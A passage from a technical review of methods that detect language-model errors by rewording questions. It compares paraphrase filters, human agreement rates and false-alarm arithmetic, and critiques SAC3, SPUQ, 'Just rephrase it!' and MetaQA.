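| Qwen3 8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after the first stage | 80.4% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after both stages | 87.5% | 0.93 |

The two Qwen3 models paraphrased conservatively, while the untrained Qwen2.5 3B changed the meaning in more than a third of its paraphrases. The larger models did well on both measures, so the trade-off depends heavily on which model writes the paraphrases. Two of the figures are somewhat suspect because DeepSeek-V3 graded its own paraphrases and the trained generator was trained using the same judge that later graded it.

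More varied paraphrases did change the answers more. Yu and colleagues had several models write eight paraphrases of each question, kept those that the judge accepted, and gave them to Qwen3 8B. On a set of simple factual questions, Qwen3 8B answered every paraphrase correctly for 10.8% of the questions when it had written the paraphrases itself, and for 5.7% when DeepSeek-V3 had written more varied ones. The more varied wordings may expose more of the model's inconsistency, or they may contain more changes of meaning that the judge missed. Telling these explanations apart requires a good filter for changes of meaning.

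### Filters and weights

The July 2026 paper by Faghih and colleagues has one of the fullest sets of checks. A paraphrase has to pass three of them.

1. It must share less than 80% of its words with the original, counted against the shorter of the two texts. This removes near copies.
2. GPT-4.1 mini must answer yes when asked whether the two questions have the same meaning, carry the same assumptions and could replace each other.
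3. A smaller model, BART-large, must find that each question entails the other, with a score above 0.75 in both directions.

A text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Anna bought a red car" entails "Anna bought a car", but not the reverse, so checking both directions catches a paraphrase that drops or adds a detail. But a question is neither true nor false, so it isn't obvious what an entailment score measures when both texts are questions. The check is probably best used to supplement another check.

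The word-overlap rule can work against the other two. The table below applies it to the four Jay-Z paraphrases, counting "Jay-Z" as two words. The last column gives each paraphrase's ROUGE-L similarity to the original. ROUGE-L, one of the measures Gao and colleagues tried, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

| Paraphrase | GPT-3's answer | Shared words | ROUGE-L |
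|---|---|---|---|
| "Will Jay-Z hit the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar does?" | No | 91% | 0.87 |
| "Before Kendrick Lamar, will Jay-Z reach the age of 60?" | Yes | 100% | 0.73 |
| "Is it possible that Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" | No | 64% | 0.52 |
| "Is it likely that Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar does?" | Yes | 64% | 0.50 |

The overlap rule would discard both faithful paraphrases and keep both altered ones, so only the judge and the entailment check could catch the changes in meaning. It would also discard a useful test, since the second paraphrase only reorders the original's words, yet GPT-3 switched its answer from no to yes. Mild edits affect a model's answers less on average, but counting shared words is a crude way to predict which edits will change an answer.

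Gao and colleagues' weighted average keeps every paraphrase and relies on low weights to limit the effect of bad ones. With the ROUGE-L weights above, the agreement score is (0.87 + 0.52) / 2.62, or about 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a plain average. The two altered paraphrases together hold 39% of the weight instead of 50%. This helps a little, but ROUGE-L compares words, not meanings, so it gives a faithful reordering a lower weight than a faithful word swap, and it would give nearly full weight to a paraphrase that only changed "for" to "from".

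Similarity measures have the same weakness when testers use them as filters. Chataigner and colleagues built automatic checks from sentence similarity, a test for unnatural phrasing and rules about parts of speech, then compared them with human judgments. For preposition edits, the checks raised the share of acceptable paraphrases from about 70% to 89%. They did not help with synonyms, where about 70% were acceptable before filtering and 67% after. One sentence that passed the checks described a "family for young kids".

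Requiring several judges to agree is stricter than using one. In the July paper, adding GPT-5 as a second judge on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, cut the average number of paraphrases per problem from 8.4 to 7.3. Adding GPT-5.4 mini instead cut it to 4.4. The two judges evidently differ greatly in strictness, and the smaller one may well have rejected many good paraphrases.

The stricter filter made GPT-4.1 mini look more consistent, but not Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model. Faghih and colleagues counted how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across the paraphrases. When GPT-5 was added as a second judge, this rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini and rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen3 0.6B. Bad paraphrases may cause a large share of the differences for a strong model, but they hardly affect the total for a weak model because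 it has so many real ones. The drop for GPT-4.1 mini amounts to about a dozen problems, so this is only weak evidence.

In the July paper, GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the paraphrases and served as the first judge, so it could misread a question when rewording it and then miss the error when judging. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an October paper by the same group, kept GPT-4.1 mini as the writer but used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini as judges.

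### What people found when they checked

Human checks measure two things that are easy to confuse: how often a person agrees with the filter, and how often two people agree with each other. High agreement with the filter is less reassuring if people can't agree on what counts as the same question.

In the July paper, five people judged whether the two questions in about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". The October paper reports a similar check on 1,072 pairs.

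| Question set | Pairs, July | Agreement with filter, July | Pairs, October | Agreement with filter, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 460 | 96.9% | 460 | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 232 | 98.0% | 232 | 98.0% |
| GSM8K | 380 | 92.4%, or 97.7% with two judges | 380 | 97.7% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 180 | 94.6% | none | none |

The July and October papers almost certainly report the same annotations. The October paper doesn't mention reuse, but all three of its pair counts match July's, two of its percentages are identical, and the third equals July's result with two judges. A new round of checking would be unlikely to reproduce every figure exactly, especially after a change of judges. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence.

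Faghih and colleagues state in the October paper that the percentages measure how often people agreed with the filter, not how often the five annotators agreed with each other. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't know whether a second would have agreed. Both papers present the exercise as a check on the paraphrases that the filter kept. If so, annotators judged that between 2% and 8% of those paraphrases asked something different from the original. The figures don't measure how many good paraphrases the filter rejected.

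Chataigner and colleagues measured how much people agreed on whether a paraphrase was valid, meaning that it followed the paraphrasing instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. The paraphrases reworded short scenes from BBQ, a test for social bias, and left the questions unchanged. Two annotators independently judged 4,452 paraphrases, and a third broke ties.

They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

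κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each cell in the next table gives the figure for GPT-4o first, then the one for DeepSeek-V3.1. The column on changed meaning shows the share of paraphrases that the annotators rejected, multiplied by the share of those rejections that they attributed to a change in meaning.

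| Edit | Text changed | Valid | Changed meaning | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 7% / 14% | 82% / 65% | 2% / 2% | 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Synonyms | 26% / 26% | 77% / 62% | 9% / 20% | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Active or passive voice | 14% / 26% | 33% / 39% | 21% / 11% | 0.51 / 0.33 |
| Formal style | 23% / 23% | 92% / 89% | 2% / 4% | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| African American English | 5% / 22% | 72% / 76% | 0% / 1% | 0.45 / 0.59 |

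How often an edit changed the meaning depended more on its type than on its size. Formal restyling changed almost as much of the text as synonym substitution but altered the meaning far less often. At least a tenth of the attempts to change the voice altered the meaning, though this should be a purely grammatical operation. The true rates may be higher than those in the table, because each rejected paraphrase seems to have only one recorded fault. A paraphrase recorded as breaking the instructions could also have changed the meaning.

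The low kappa for synonyms measures agreement on the whole verdict on validity, and most of the disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural. Two of the three annotators were not native speakers of English, and none had formal expertise in African American English. But some disagreements were about meaning. When "missed a lot of work" became "avoided a lot of work", one annotator thought the claim had changed and another accepted the rewording.

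Oh and colleagues checked most directly whether a paraphrase has the same correct answer as the original. Two people judged 50 pairs from each of three setups. ChatGPT's paraphrases kept the answer in 92% of pairs. GPT-3's kept it in 83% when the prompt included sample paraphrases to imitate and 77% when it did not. With only 50 pairs, ChatGPT's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

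Agreement between the two annotators was 0.21 on whether the questions had the same answer and 0.24 on whether they had the same meaning. Oh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different standards and note that both annotators ranked the three setups in the same order. Questions with the same meaning must have the same answer, so the share with the same answer should be at least as large as the share with the same meaning. It was slightly smaller for ChatGPT (92% against 93%) and for GPT-3 without samples (77% against 79%), which also suggests noise in the annotations.

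Kappa can be as low as 0.21 even when annotators agree on most pairs, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. The paper doesn't specify whether the figure is Cohen's kappa. If it is, and each annotator said "same answer" for 84% of the pairs, the average across the three setups, then chance agreement would be 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, and a kappa of 0.21 would mean they actually agreed on 79% of the pairs. Each would have rejected 16% of the pairs, and they would have disagreed on 21%, so both would have rejected only about 5%. When one annotator judged that a paraphrase had changed the answer, the other would have agreed about a third of the time.

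A model judge can match one person's verdicts very closely, but people do not seem to share a single standard for borderline cases, which limits what any filter can achieve. A tester can narrow the standard by asking only whether two questions have the same correct answer. Error detection requires that judgment, and it depends less on taste than judging whether a sentence sounds natural or means exactly the same thing.

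### Ambiguous questions

Paraphrasing a question that has more than one reading can remove the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues give the example "When did the team win the championship?", which names neither the team nor the championship. To rewrite a question, a model must first interpret it, and it may write its interpretation into the new version. A rewording such as "In what year did the team take its first league title?" reads smoothly, but it specifies a league title and the team's first win, which the original did not.

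Chen and colleagues tried to detect ambiguous questions by changing them slightly and checking whether the answers varied. They tested Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that handles images, on 720 questions about photographs. Some of the questions were ambiguous because they could refer to more than one object. Their method, which replaces a few influential words with dictionary synonyms, had an AUROC of 0.708 for detecting ambiguous questions, not wrong answers. When a language model paraphrased the questions freely, AUROC fell to 0.637, no better than the 0.644 from resampling answers to the original questions. Answers to ambiguous questions also varied less after paraphrasing than under plain resampling, as one would expect if the paraphrases had removed some of the ambiguity.

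A stricter instruction did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues had a language model, rather than ordinary code, apply their fixed rules, AUROC fell on all four of their datasets, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. The drops were modest, and the models were small.

Paraphrasing can remove an ambiguity from a question without the user knowing, which can mislead someone looking for wrong answers. If the paraphrases match the answering model's interpretation, all the answers agree and the user never learns that the question had another meaning. If the paraphrases have a different meaning, the answers change and the detector flags an original answer that was correct under the model's interpretation.

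Spread-out answers aren't a reliable sign of ambiguity either. With a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, the rule-based detector missed 164 of the 540 ambiguous questions about photographs. In 154 of these, it was unclear which object the question meant, and the model often picked the most obvious one every time. The detector also wrongly flagged 46 of the 180 clear questions. Of these, 22 asked the model to count something, so the model was probably unsure of the number rather than the question's meaning.

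Hou and colleagues' input clarification method deliberately varies the reading of a question by filling in missing details, such as the country, so different answers are expected. An equivalence filter would correctly reject these clarifications because they differ in meaning. A tester who wants to detect both ambiguity and unstable answers needs clarifications to check whether the reading matters, and paraphrases of a single reading to check whether the answer stays the same.

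### How many false alarms to expect

Even a small rate of bad paraphrases adds up. Suppose a model answers the original question correctly, and also answers every paraphrase correctly, but a share r of the paraphrases have a different correct answer. A detector that flags any disagreement will flag this correct answer whenever at least one of k paraphrases has slipped. If slips occur independently, the chance of that is

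1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance (r) of changing the question's meaning, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, for five paraphrases and 40% for ten. The next table adds rates from the human checks.

| Paraphrases | Share that slip | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| ChatGPT without a filter (Oh and colleagues) | 8% | 34% | 57% |
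| GSM8K, one judge (Faghih and colleagues, July) | 7.6% | 33% | 55% |
| GSM8K, two judges (Faghih and colleagues, July) | 2.3% | 11% | 21% |
| TruthfulQA, one judge (Faghih and colleagues, July) | 2% | 10% | 18% |

Faghih and colleagues count every paraphrase that asks a different question, even if the answer stays the same, so bad paraphrases may cause fewer false alarms than the table suggests. But false alarms can also occur when the wording does not change. In their October paper, Faghih and colleagues ran the same arithmetic prompts twice at temperature 0, and 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

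An average score is less affected by one stray paraphrase, which lowers it only to 0.8 when there are five. A detector that flags an answer only when the score falls below 0.8 would need at least two disagreements among five paraphrases, or at least three among ten. To see how this affects error detection, suppose that each paraphrase of a wrongly answered question has a 30% chance of changing the answer.

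| Rule | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five paraphrases, any disagreement | 23% | 83% |
| Five paraphrases, score below 0.8 | 2% | 47% |
| Ten paraphrases, any disagreement | 40% | 97% |
| Ten paraphrases, score below 0.8 | 1% | 62% |

When any disagreement triggers a flag, using more paraphrases catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. When the flag depends on the average score, using more paraphrases catches more errors and flags fewer correct answers, because the measured share of disagreements gets closer to its true value.

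The better rule depends on what happens after an answer is flagged. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. With five paraphrases, flagging any disagreement produces about 166 correct warnings and 181 false ones, while using the average score produces about 94 correct warnings and 18 false ones. If a flag only triggers a quick lookup, flagging any disagreement may be worth the extra work. If a person has to investigate each case, that rule would have them spend more than half their time on correct answers.

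An average also shows how much the answers disagree. Under the stricter rule, where any disagreement counts, one disagreement out of five gets the same verdict as five out of five. Averaging gives these cases scores of 0.8 and 0, so a user can start with the most doubtful answers.

Both calculations assume that slips are independent, which is probably false. A model that writes all the paraphrases in one call may apply the same misreading to each, and an ambiguous question leads to more slips than a clear one. In the extreme case, 5% of questions have only bad paraphrases and the rest have none, so either rule would flag 5% of the correct answers. That is better than the 23% calculated for the any-disagreement rule with five paraphrases, but worse than the 2% for the average, because averaging cannot cancel an error that every paraphrase shares.

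If the budget is tight, a tester could check equivalence only for the paraphrases that changed the answer, since only these can cause a false alarm. Suppose the check catches four out of five changes in meaning. The rate of uncaught changes then falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a false alarm from five independent paraphrases falls from 23% to about 5%. However, a judge who is too strict may also dismiss a faithful paraphrase that exposed a real error.

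## The first detectors built on reworded questions

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers built the first working error detectors based on perturbed prompts. They tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and similar models. Newer systems have replaced those models, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The detectors still deserve a close look because later methods build on them, and because some of their most impressive results came from tests that a model could pass without any relevant knowledge.

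### Comparing questions together with their answers

SAC3, the method of Zhang and colleagues, follows the usual procedure up to the comparison. A language model rewords the original question k times (ten in the main experiments), a filter removes any versions whose meaning has changed, and the model under test answers each remaining question n times. A model then compares each new question-and-answer pair with P₀, the original question paired with the answer under test. The new pair scores 0 if the model classifies the two pairs as semantically equivalent and 1 otherwise.

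The score is the average over all the new pairs:

Z = (1 / nk) × (sum of C(P₀, Pᵢⱼ) over the k questions and n answers)

Here Pᵢⱼ is question j paired with its i-th answer, and C is the 0 or 1 from the comparison. Zhang and colleagues set n to 1, so with ten paraphrases the score Z is the share of the ten pairs that conflict with the original. Z is therefore one minus an agreement score, and a high value suggests that the original answer may be wrong. A fuller version of SAC3 also asks a second model the questions.

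Comparing whole question-answer pairs avoids confusion when a rewording reverses "yes" and "no", and it also works when an answer says neither. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether North Dakota had ever had a US senator who studied at MIT. It answered yes and named Quentin Burdick, and it did the same when they repeated the question. When they reworded the question, it said that it lacked current information and knew of no such senator. Exact matching can't handle that answer, but a model comparing the pairs can detect the conflict. However, any mistake the model makes in this comparison affects the score.

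As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to the original question and compared them in the same way. The table gives the AUROC of both methods with GPT-3.5.

| Question set | Answers under test | Resampling | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Written by the researchers | 65.9% | 99.4% |
| Did this state have a senator from this college? | Written by the researchers | 56.1% | 99.7% |
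| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | GPT-3.5's own | 74.2% | 81.3% |
| NQ-open (general knowledge) | GPT-3.5's own | 70.5% | 77.2% |

The gains flattened after about five paraphrases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice. Rewording is almost perfect in the top two rows but adds about seven points in the bottom two. The design of the first two tests can explain much of this gap.

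### When the right answer is always the same

The right answer is always yes in the prime set, because all 500 numbers are prime, and always no in the senator set, because no senator fits the description. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the wrong answers themselves, such as "No, it is not a prime number", instead of testing answers that GPT-3.5 had given. They mixed these with an equal number of right ones.

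They defend this choice on two grounds. Most of GPT-3.5's replies to these questions really were a yes or a no, like the planted answers, and a good detector should be able to judge an answer whatever its origin. Both points are fair, but planting the answers changes what AUROC measures. Suppose the model gives one consistent reply to all the rewordings of a question. If that reply is right, a planted wrong answer gets a score of 1 and a planted right answer gets 0. If the reply is wrong, the scores swap. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly after rewording. A randomly chosen wrong answer then outscores a randomly chosen right one with probability a², and the two tie with probability 2a(1 − a). Counting ties as half,

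AUROC = a² + a(1 − a) = a

So in this simple case, the AUROC is the model's accuracy on the reworded questions. When the right answer is always yes, a model can reach 100% accuracy by always saying yes.

The obvious control is to add composite numbers, such as 3737 (37 × 101). The next table shows how SAC3 would score a model that answers every reworded question with "yes, it is prime."

| Test set | Score of right answers | Score of wrong answers | AUROC |
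|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Composites only | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Equal numbers of both | Half 0, half 1 | Half 0, half 1 | 50% |

The model knows nothing about primes in any of the three rows. Only the mixed set makes that visible.

A general preference for "yes" cannot explain both of SAC3's near-perfect results, because "no" is the answer that scores well on the senator set. But a model's default answer may depend on the wording. If "Is 3691 a prime number?" tends to get a "no" and "Is the number 3691 prime?" a "yes", rewording would catch every planted error on the prime set even if the model never tested any number for divisors. The same could happen on the senator set if the rewordings tend to get a cautious "not that I know of", as they did for North Dakota.

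There is some evidence that the original wordings had defaults like this. Both sets of questions come from a different team's paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). On the original wordings, GPT-4 wrongly called 74.8% of the primes composite and, in 87.0% of the senator cases, wrongly claimed that a matching senator existed. ChatGPT's error rates were 67.8% and 30.6%. Raising the temperature to 0.9 hardly helped ChatGPT, which still got 62.4% of the primes wrong.

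The team that built the sets wanted to study the false claims that models produce to justify a wrong answer, and a single right answer suited that purpose. For example, a model that labels a prime number composite usually lists factors, which are easy to check. The single right answer became a problem when researchers used the sets to test detectors, which have to tell right answers from wrong ones.

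Zhang, Press and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a model could work out whether a number is prime before it answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with yes or no in more than 95% of replies. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, models of this type cannot test a large enough number for primality in the single step that produces the first word. The replies to the reworded questions about 3691 also began with "Yes", so that word probably came from memory or from a default. Memory is plausible for numbers below 20,000, since lists of small primes are common. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the error rate on primes fell to 0.4% for ChatGPT and 7.4% for GPT-4, and both models answered every senator question correctly. The models made most of these errors because they answered too soon, so SAC3's results may not fully apply to models that reason before they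 answer.

### What composite numbers revealed

The same set of primes misled readers of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Its first experiment used only primes, and GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) repeated the experiment with 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at identifying primes and that only the default guess had changed between versions.

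Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composites of their own. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it was right on 99.8% of the composites, 2.4% of the primes and 51.1% overall. The March version was right on 84.0% overall, which doesn't fit the claim that all four were equally bad. The choice of composites probably explains part of the disagreement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and a model can tell from the last digit that those aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. A control for SAC3 would need these harder composites, or a model could pass by spotting even numbers and calling everything else prime.

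Models newer than those of 2023 also fall back on default answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models simple inferences, such as whether someone who is "probably" going to be at a party "might" be there. Most models leaned toward one answer, yes or no depending on the model, whatever the logic required. The paper proposes the competence floor, the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where yes is right and its accuracy on questions where no is right. A model that always says yes gets a floor of 0, and only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. By this measure, GPT-4's 51.1% in June 2023 becomes 2.4%. The floor requires both kinds of question, so it can't be computed for a test like SAC3's.

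Small changes in wording can also change a model's default answer. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put 3,394 English questions, mostly about legal texts, to five models in several forms. When given two options, GPT-4o chose the first, such as "valid", for 2,129 of the questions. It accepted that option only 1,249 times when asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this clause valid?" It accepted it 1,476 times when the wording was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where answering "no" means accepting the option.

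Braun concludes that models lean toward the word "no" in English, but GPT-4o's counts seem to fit better with a tendency to reject the claim it is given. In the "disagree" version, where "no" means accepting the claim, a consistent GPT-4o would have said no 2,129 times, and it did so far less often. Under either reading, rewording a yes-or-no question can change the answer by changing the model's default, so a flip to the right answer doesn't show that the model knew it.

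### How much of SAC3's result survives

Zhang and colleagues also tested SAC3 on sets where every planted answer was wrong. They flagged any answer that scored above 0.5. The table shows the share of planted errors that each method caught.

| Model | Primes, resampling | Primes, rewording | Senators, resampling | Senators, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.2% | 93.2% | 29.6% | 97.0% |
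| GPT-4 | 38.3% | 91.1% | 18.4% | 61.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 26.9% | 90.3% | 19.2% | 66.3% |

The figures in this comparison of models almost certainly cover only wrong answers, although the paper describes the comparison as balanced between right and wrong ones. The GPT-3.5 figures are identical to those from the paper's test with only wrong answers. A detector that flagged every answer would score 100% on such a test, so the figures don't measure false alarms.

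Even so, GPT-4's senator result is much weaker than GPT-3.5's. The planted answer was always yes, so SAC3 missed an error whenever GPT-4 still answered yes to about half or more of the rewordings, which happened on 38% of the questions. GPT-4 had also invented senators most often in the original tests, so a plausible explanation is that it defaulted to yes more strongly and fewer rewordings changed its answer. PaLM 2's result is similar. The 99.7% that GPT-3.5 reached on senators therefore seems specific to that model and that kind of question.

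The resampling figures for GPT-4 are also about what one would expect from its accuracy. Resampling catches a planted error when the model tends to answer the original question correctly. GPT-4 answered 25% of the prime questions and 13% of the senator questions correctly, and resampling caught 38% and 18% of the errors. The pattern does not hold for GPT-3.5 on senators, where ChatGPT had been right 69% of the time but resampling caught only 30% of the errors. Perhaps the model had changed in the meantime, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou found for primes.

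The two sets with the models' own answers are better evidence. For each, people judged 250 answers by comparing them with the known solution, and a model could not do well by always saying the same thing. The gains were smaller but consistent across models, and six gains in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. GPT-3.5 gained about 7 points on both sets, GPT-4 gained 7.5 and 6.6, and PaLM 2 gained 7.0 and 4.8.

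It is less clear that the wording caused all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues resampled at a temperature of 1, but they report a temperature of 0 for perturbing questions and checking consistency, which appears to include answering the reworded questions. A high temperature can make a model abandon a correct answer by chance, which would cause false alarms only in resampling. It could also help resampling by exposing more errors, so it is hard to guess which method the difference favored. Running the resampling baseline at several temperatures would have shown this. Rewording also used more model calls, which could explain some of the gain.

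### A higher temperature alongside the paraphrases

Temperature is an even bigger complication for SPUQ, the method of Gao and colleagues, because it deliberately gives each variant its own temperature as well as its own prompt. The prompt may contain a paraphrase, "dummy tokens" such as tabs or extra question marks, or a different standing instruction. The usual confidence score is the weighted agreement between the variants' answers and the original answer. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four paraphrases produced the original answer, so with equal weights the confidence is 0.50. Repeating the original question would give about 0.92.

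Gao and colleagues also tried averaging the model's confidence in each answer. This method would fail in this example because it ignores whether the answers agree. GPT-3 gave its five answers probabilities of 92%, 83%, 97%, 94% and 95%, which average 92%, as high as before the paraphrasing.

SPUQ halved ECE on average across five models and four question-answering sets, with cuts of 30% to 70% in individual cases. On a news summarization set, it reduced ECE from the 39.3% obtained with resampling to 21.4% for GPT-3, and from 40.6% to 20.9% for ChatGPT. That is a large improvement, but confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 points on average, so the scores are hard to take at face value.

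It is unclear how much of this came from the paraphrases. Gao and colleagues chose SPUQ's settings, including the temperature, to minimize ECE on 30 sample questions, but for the resampling baseline they tuned only the measure of textual similarity. They published the settings from five rounds of tuning for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, starting from a temperature of 0.7.

| Rounds | Temperature | Change to the prompt | ECE | Correlation with accuracy |
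|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | Paraphrase | 8.2% | 0.690 |
| 1 | 2.0 | Paraphrase | 10.2% | 0.670 |
| 1 | 2.0 | Dummy tokens | 10.3% | 0.672 |

The selected temperature was higher in all five rounds. In the last two rows, which have the same temperature and differ only in the change to the prompt, a few tabs or question marks did as well as a full paraphrase. This hints that much of the effect came from the temperature, but the comparison covers only one model and one set of questions.

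For example, suppose a model gives its preferred answer 90% of the time at temperature 1. The temperature formula implies that it gives that answer 96% of the time at 0.7 and 75% at 2.0. If answers like this are right 75% of the time, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 closes a 21-point gap between how often the model gives the answer and how often such answers are right, without any change to the question.

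Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to perturbation, but they count temperature as a kind of perturbation, so their claim could be true even if the paraphrases contributed little. Paraphrasing did have a lower ECE than the other two prompt changes in more than half of their tests. They also found that raising the temperature helped but choosing temperatures at random did not. Nobody has yet repeated the original prompt at the same raised temperature on these models to see how much of the gain remains, so the halved ECE is weak evidence that rewording itself helps.

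### Better rankings but worse answers

*Just rephrase it!* by Yang and colleagues tests resampling with and without rewording, a comparison that SPUQ lacks. It also compares four ways of rewording questions such as "What part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food?" All four use simple rules that a person could apply by hand.

- "Reword" replaces words with synonyms: "Which region of the gastrointestinal tract initiates the initial chemical modifications to food intake?"
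- "Rephrase" also changes the structure, for example by asking in what region the food undergoes its first chemical transformations.
- "Paraphrase" rebuilds the question. The example asks both when the change happens and which section of the system causes it.
- "Expansion" makes the question longer and more detailed. The example adds that the change happens "through enzyme secretion".

The last change is risky because the added detail could push a model toward a wrong option. Two of the four options begin with "Enzymes", but the correct answer is saliva in the mouth.

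The model under test wrote ten rewordings of each question and answered them all, without any filtering. Yang and colleagues took its most common answer as the prediction and that answer's share as the confidence. They report AUROC gains of 10 to 40 points, mostly when the model always picked its most likely token. But the baseline for this claim gives every answer 100% confidence, so its AUROC is always 50% and its ECE equals the error rate. Beating this baseline shows only that rewording provides some information.

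The comparison with resampling is more useful. The table shows AUROC on three sets of multiple-choice science questions, with the range across the four kinds of rewording.

| Model and question set | Resampling | Rewording, most likely token | Rewording plus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.5% | 81.7–84.7% | 82.0–86.4% |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | 67.7% | 93.1–95.3% | 91.1–94.2% |
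| Mistral 7B, OpenBookQA | 62.4% | 79.6–83.7% | 79.4–82.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 62.1% | 62.6–68.7% | 62.0–69.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Easy | 71.7% | 81.8–83.1% | 79.1–83.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenBookQA | 59.9% | 67.8–72.1% | 69.6–72.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC-Challenge | 76.6% | 69.7–78.4% | 66.9–74.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC-Easy | 86.6% | 81.4–89.3% | 74.1–84.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, OpenBookQA | 73.3% | 67.6–73.0% | 57.4–70.6% |

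Rewording did much better than sampling alone for Mistral 7B and usually did better for Llama 2 7B. For Llama 2 13B, combining rewording with sampling did worse than sampling alone on all three sets, with every kind of rewording. But expansion without sampling did better than sampling alone on two of them.

The large gains for Mistral 7B came with a drop in accuracy. On ARC-Easy, its accuracy was 86.6% on the original questions but only 66% to 75% when its answer was decided by a vote across rewordings. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings completely destroyed a question's meaning. A garbled question makes the model's answers vary, so the most common one is often wrong and has a low share of the vote. Rewording can therefore raise AUROC by causing errors that are easy to flag.

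For this reason, Yang and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which penalizes both wrong answers and misplaced confidence. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each option and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. Their Brier scores do not support their conclusion that a well-chosen rewording without sampling matches or beats every other combination on every measure. Even with the best of the four strategies, rewording without sampling beat resampling in three of the nine rows and lost in the other six.

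SAC3 and SPUQ avoid the loss of accuracy simply by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to score it.

### Asking about the opposite

MetaQA deals with default answers more directly. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) change the answer instead of the question. The model first gives a short answer as a full sentence. It then writes several sentences that mean the same and several that mean the opposite, and judges in separate queries whether each sentence is true.

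If the original answer is right, the model should accept the sentences with the same meaning and reject the opposites. Each acceptance of a same-meaning sentence therefore counts as 0 and each rejection as 1. For opposites the values are reversed, and "not sure" always counts as 0.5. With N same-meaning sentences and M opposites, the score is

S = (sum of the N same-meaning scores + sum of the M opposite scores) / (N + M)

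MetaQA flags the answer if S is at least 0.5.

A model that agrees with everything would always score 0 if it were tested only on the same-meaning sentences, so it would look reliable. With the opposites included, its score is M / (N + M), or 0.5 when there are equal numbers of each, and MetaQA would flag every answer, right or wrong. A model that rejects everything would also score 0.5. The score still can't separate right answers from wrong ones in these cases, but a model that always agrees no longer looks reliable.

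One test question was what percentage of the brain people typically use. A model gave the popular but false answer of about 10%. When resampled, the model mostly repeated this answer, and SelfCheckGPT's score was only 0.2. The model rejected reworded versions of the claim when it judged them on their own, and it accepted the statement that people use more than 10%. MetaQA's score was 0.75.

On 1,582 questions from three sets, MetaQA caught an average of 50% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, compared with 31% for SelfCheckGPT. Of the answers MetaQA flagged, 70% were wrong, compared with 63% for SelfCheckGPT. With Mistral 7B, MetaQA's F1 score (a combined measure of these two rates) was 0.435 and SelfCheckGPT's was 0.205. MetaQA also used slightly fewer tokens.

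The baseline may have been at a disadvantage here too. The paper gives a temperature of 0.1 for all models in all experiments, but also reports that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5 in early trials. If the comparison used 0.1, resampling would have had little chance of catching errors, because a model that gives an answer 90% of the time at temperature 1 will repeat it almost every time at 0.1.

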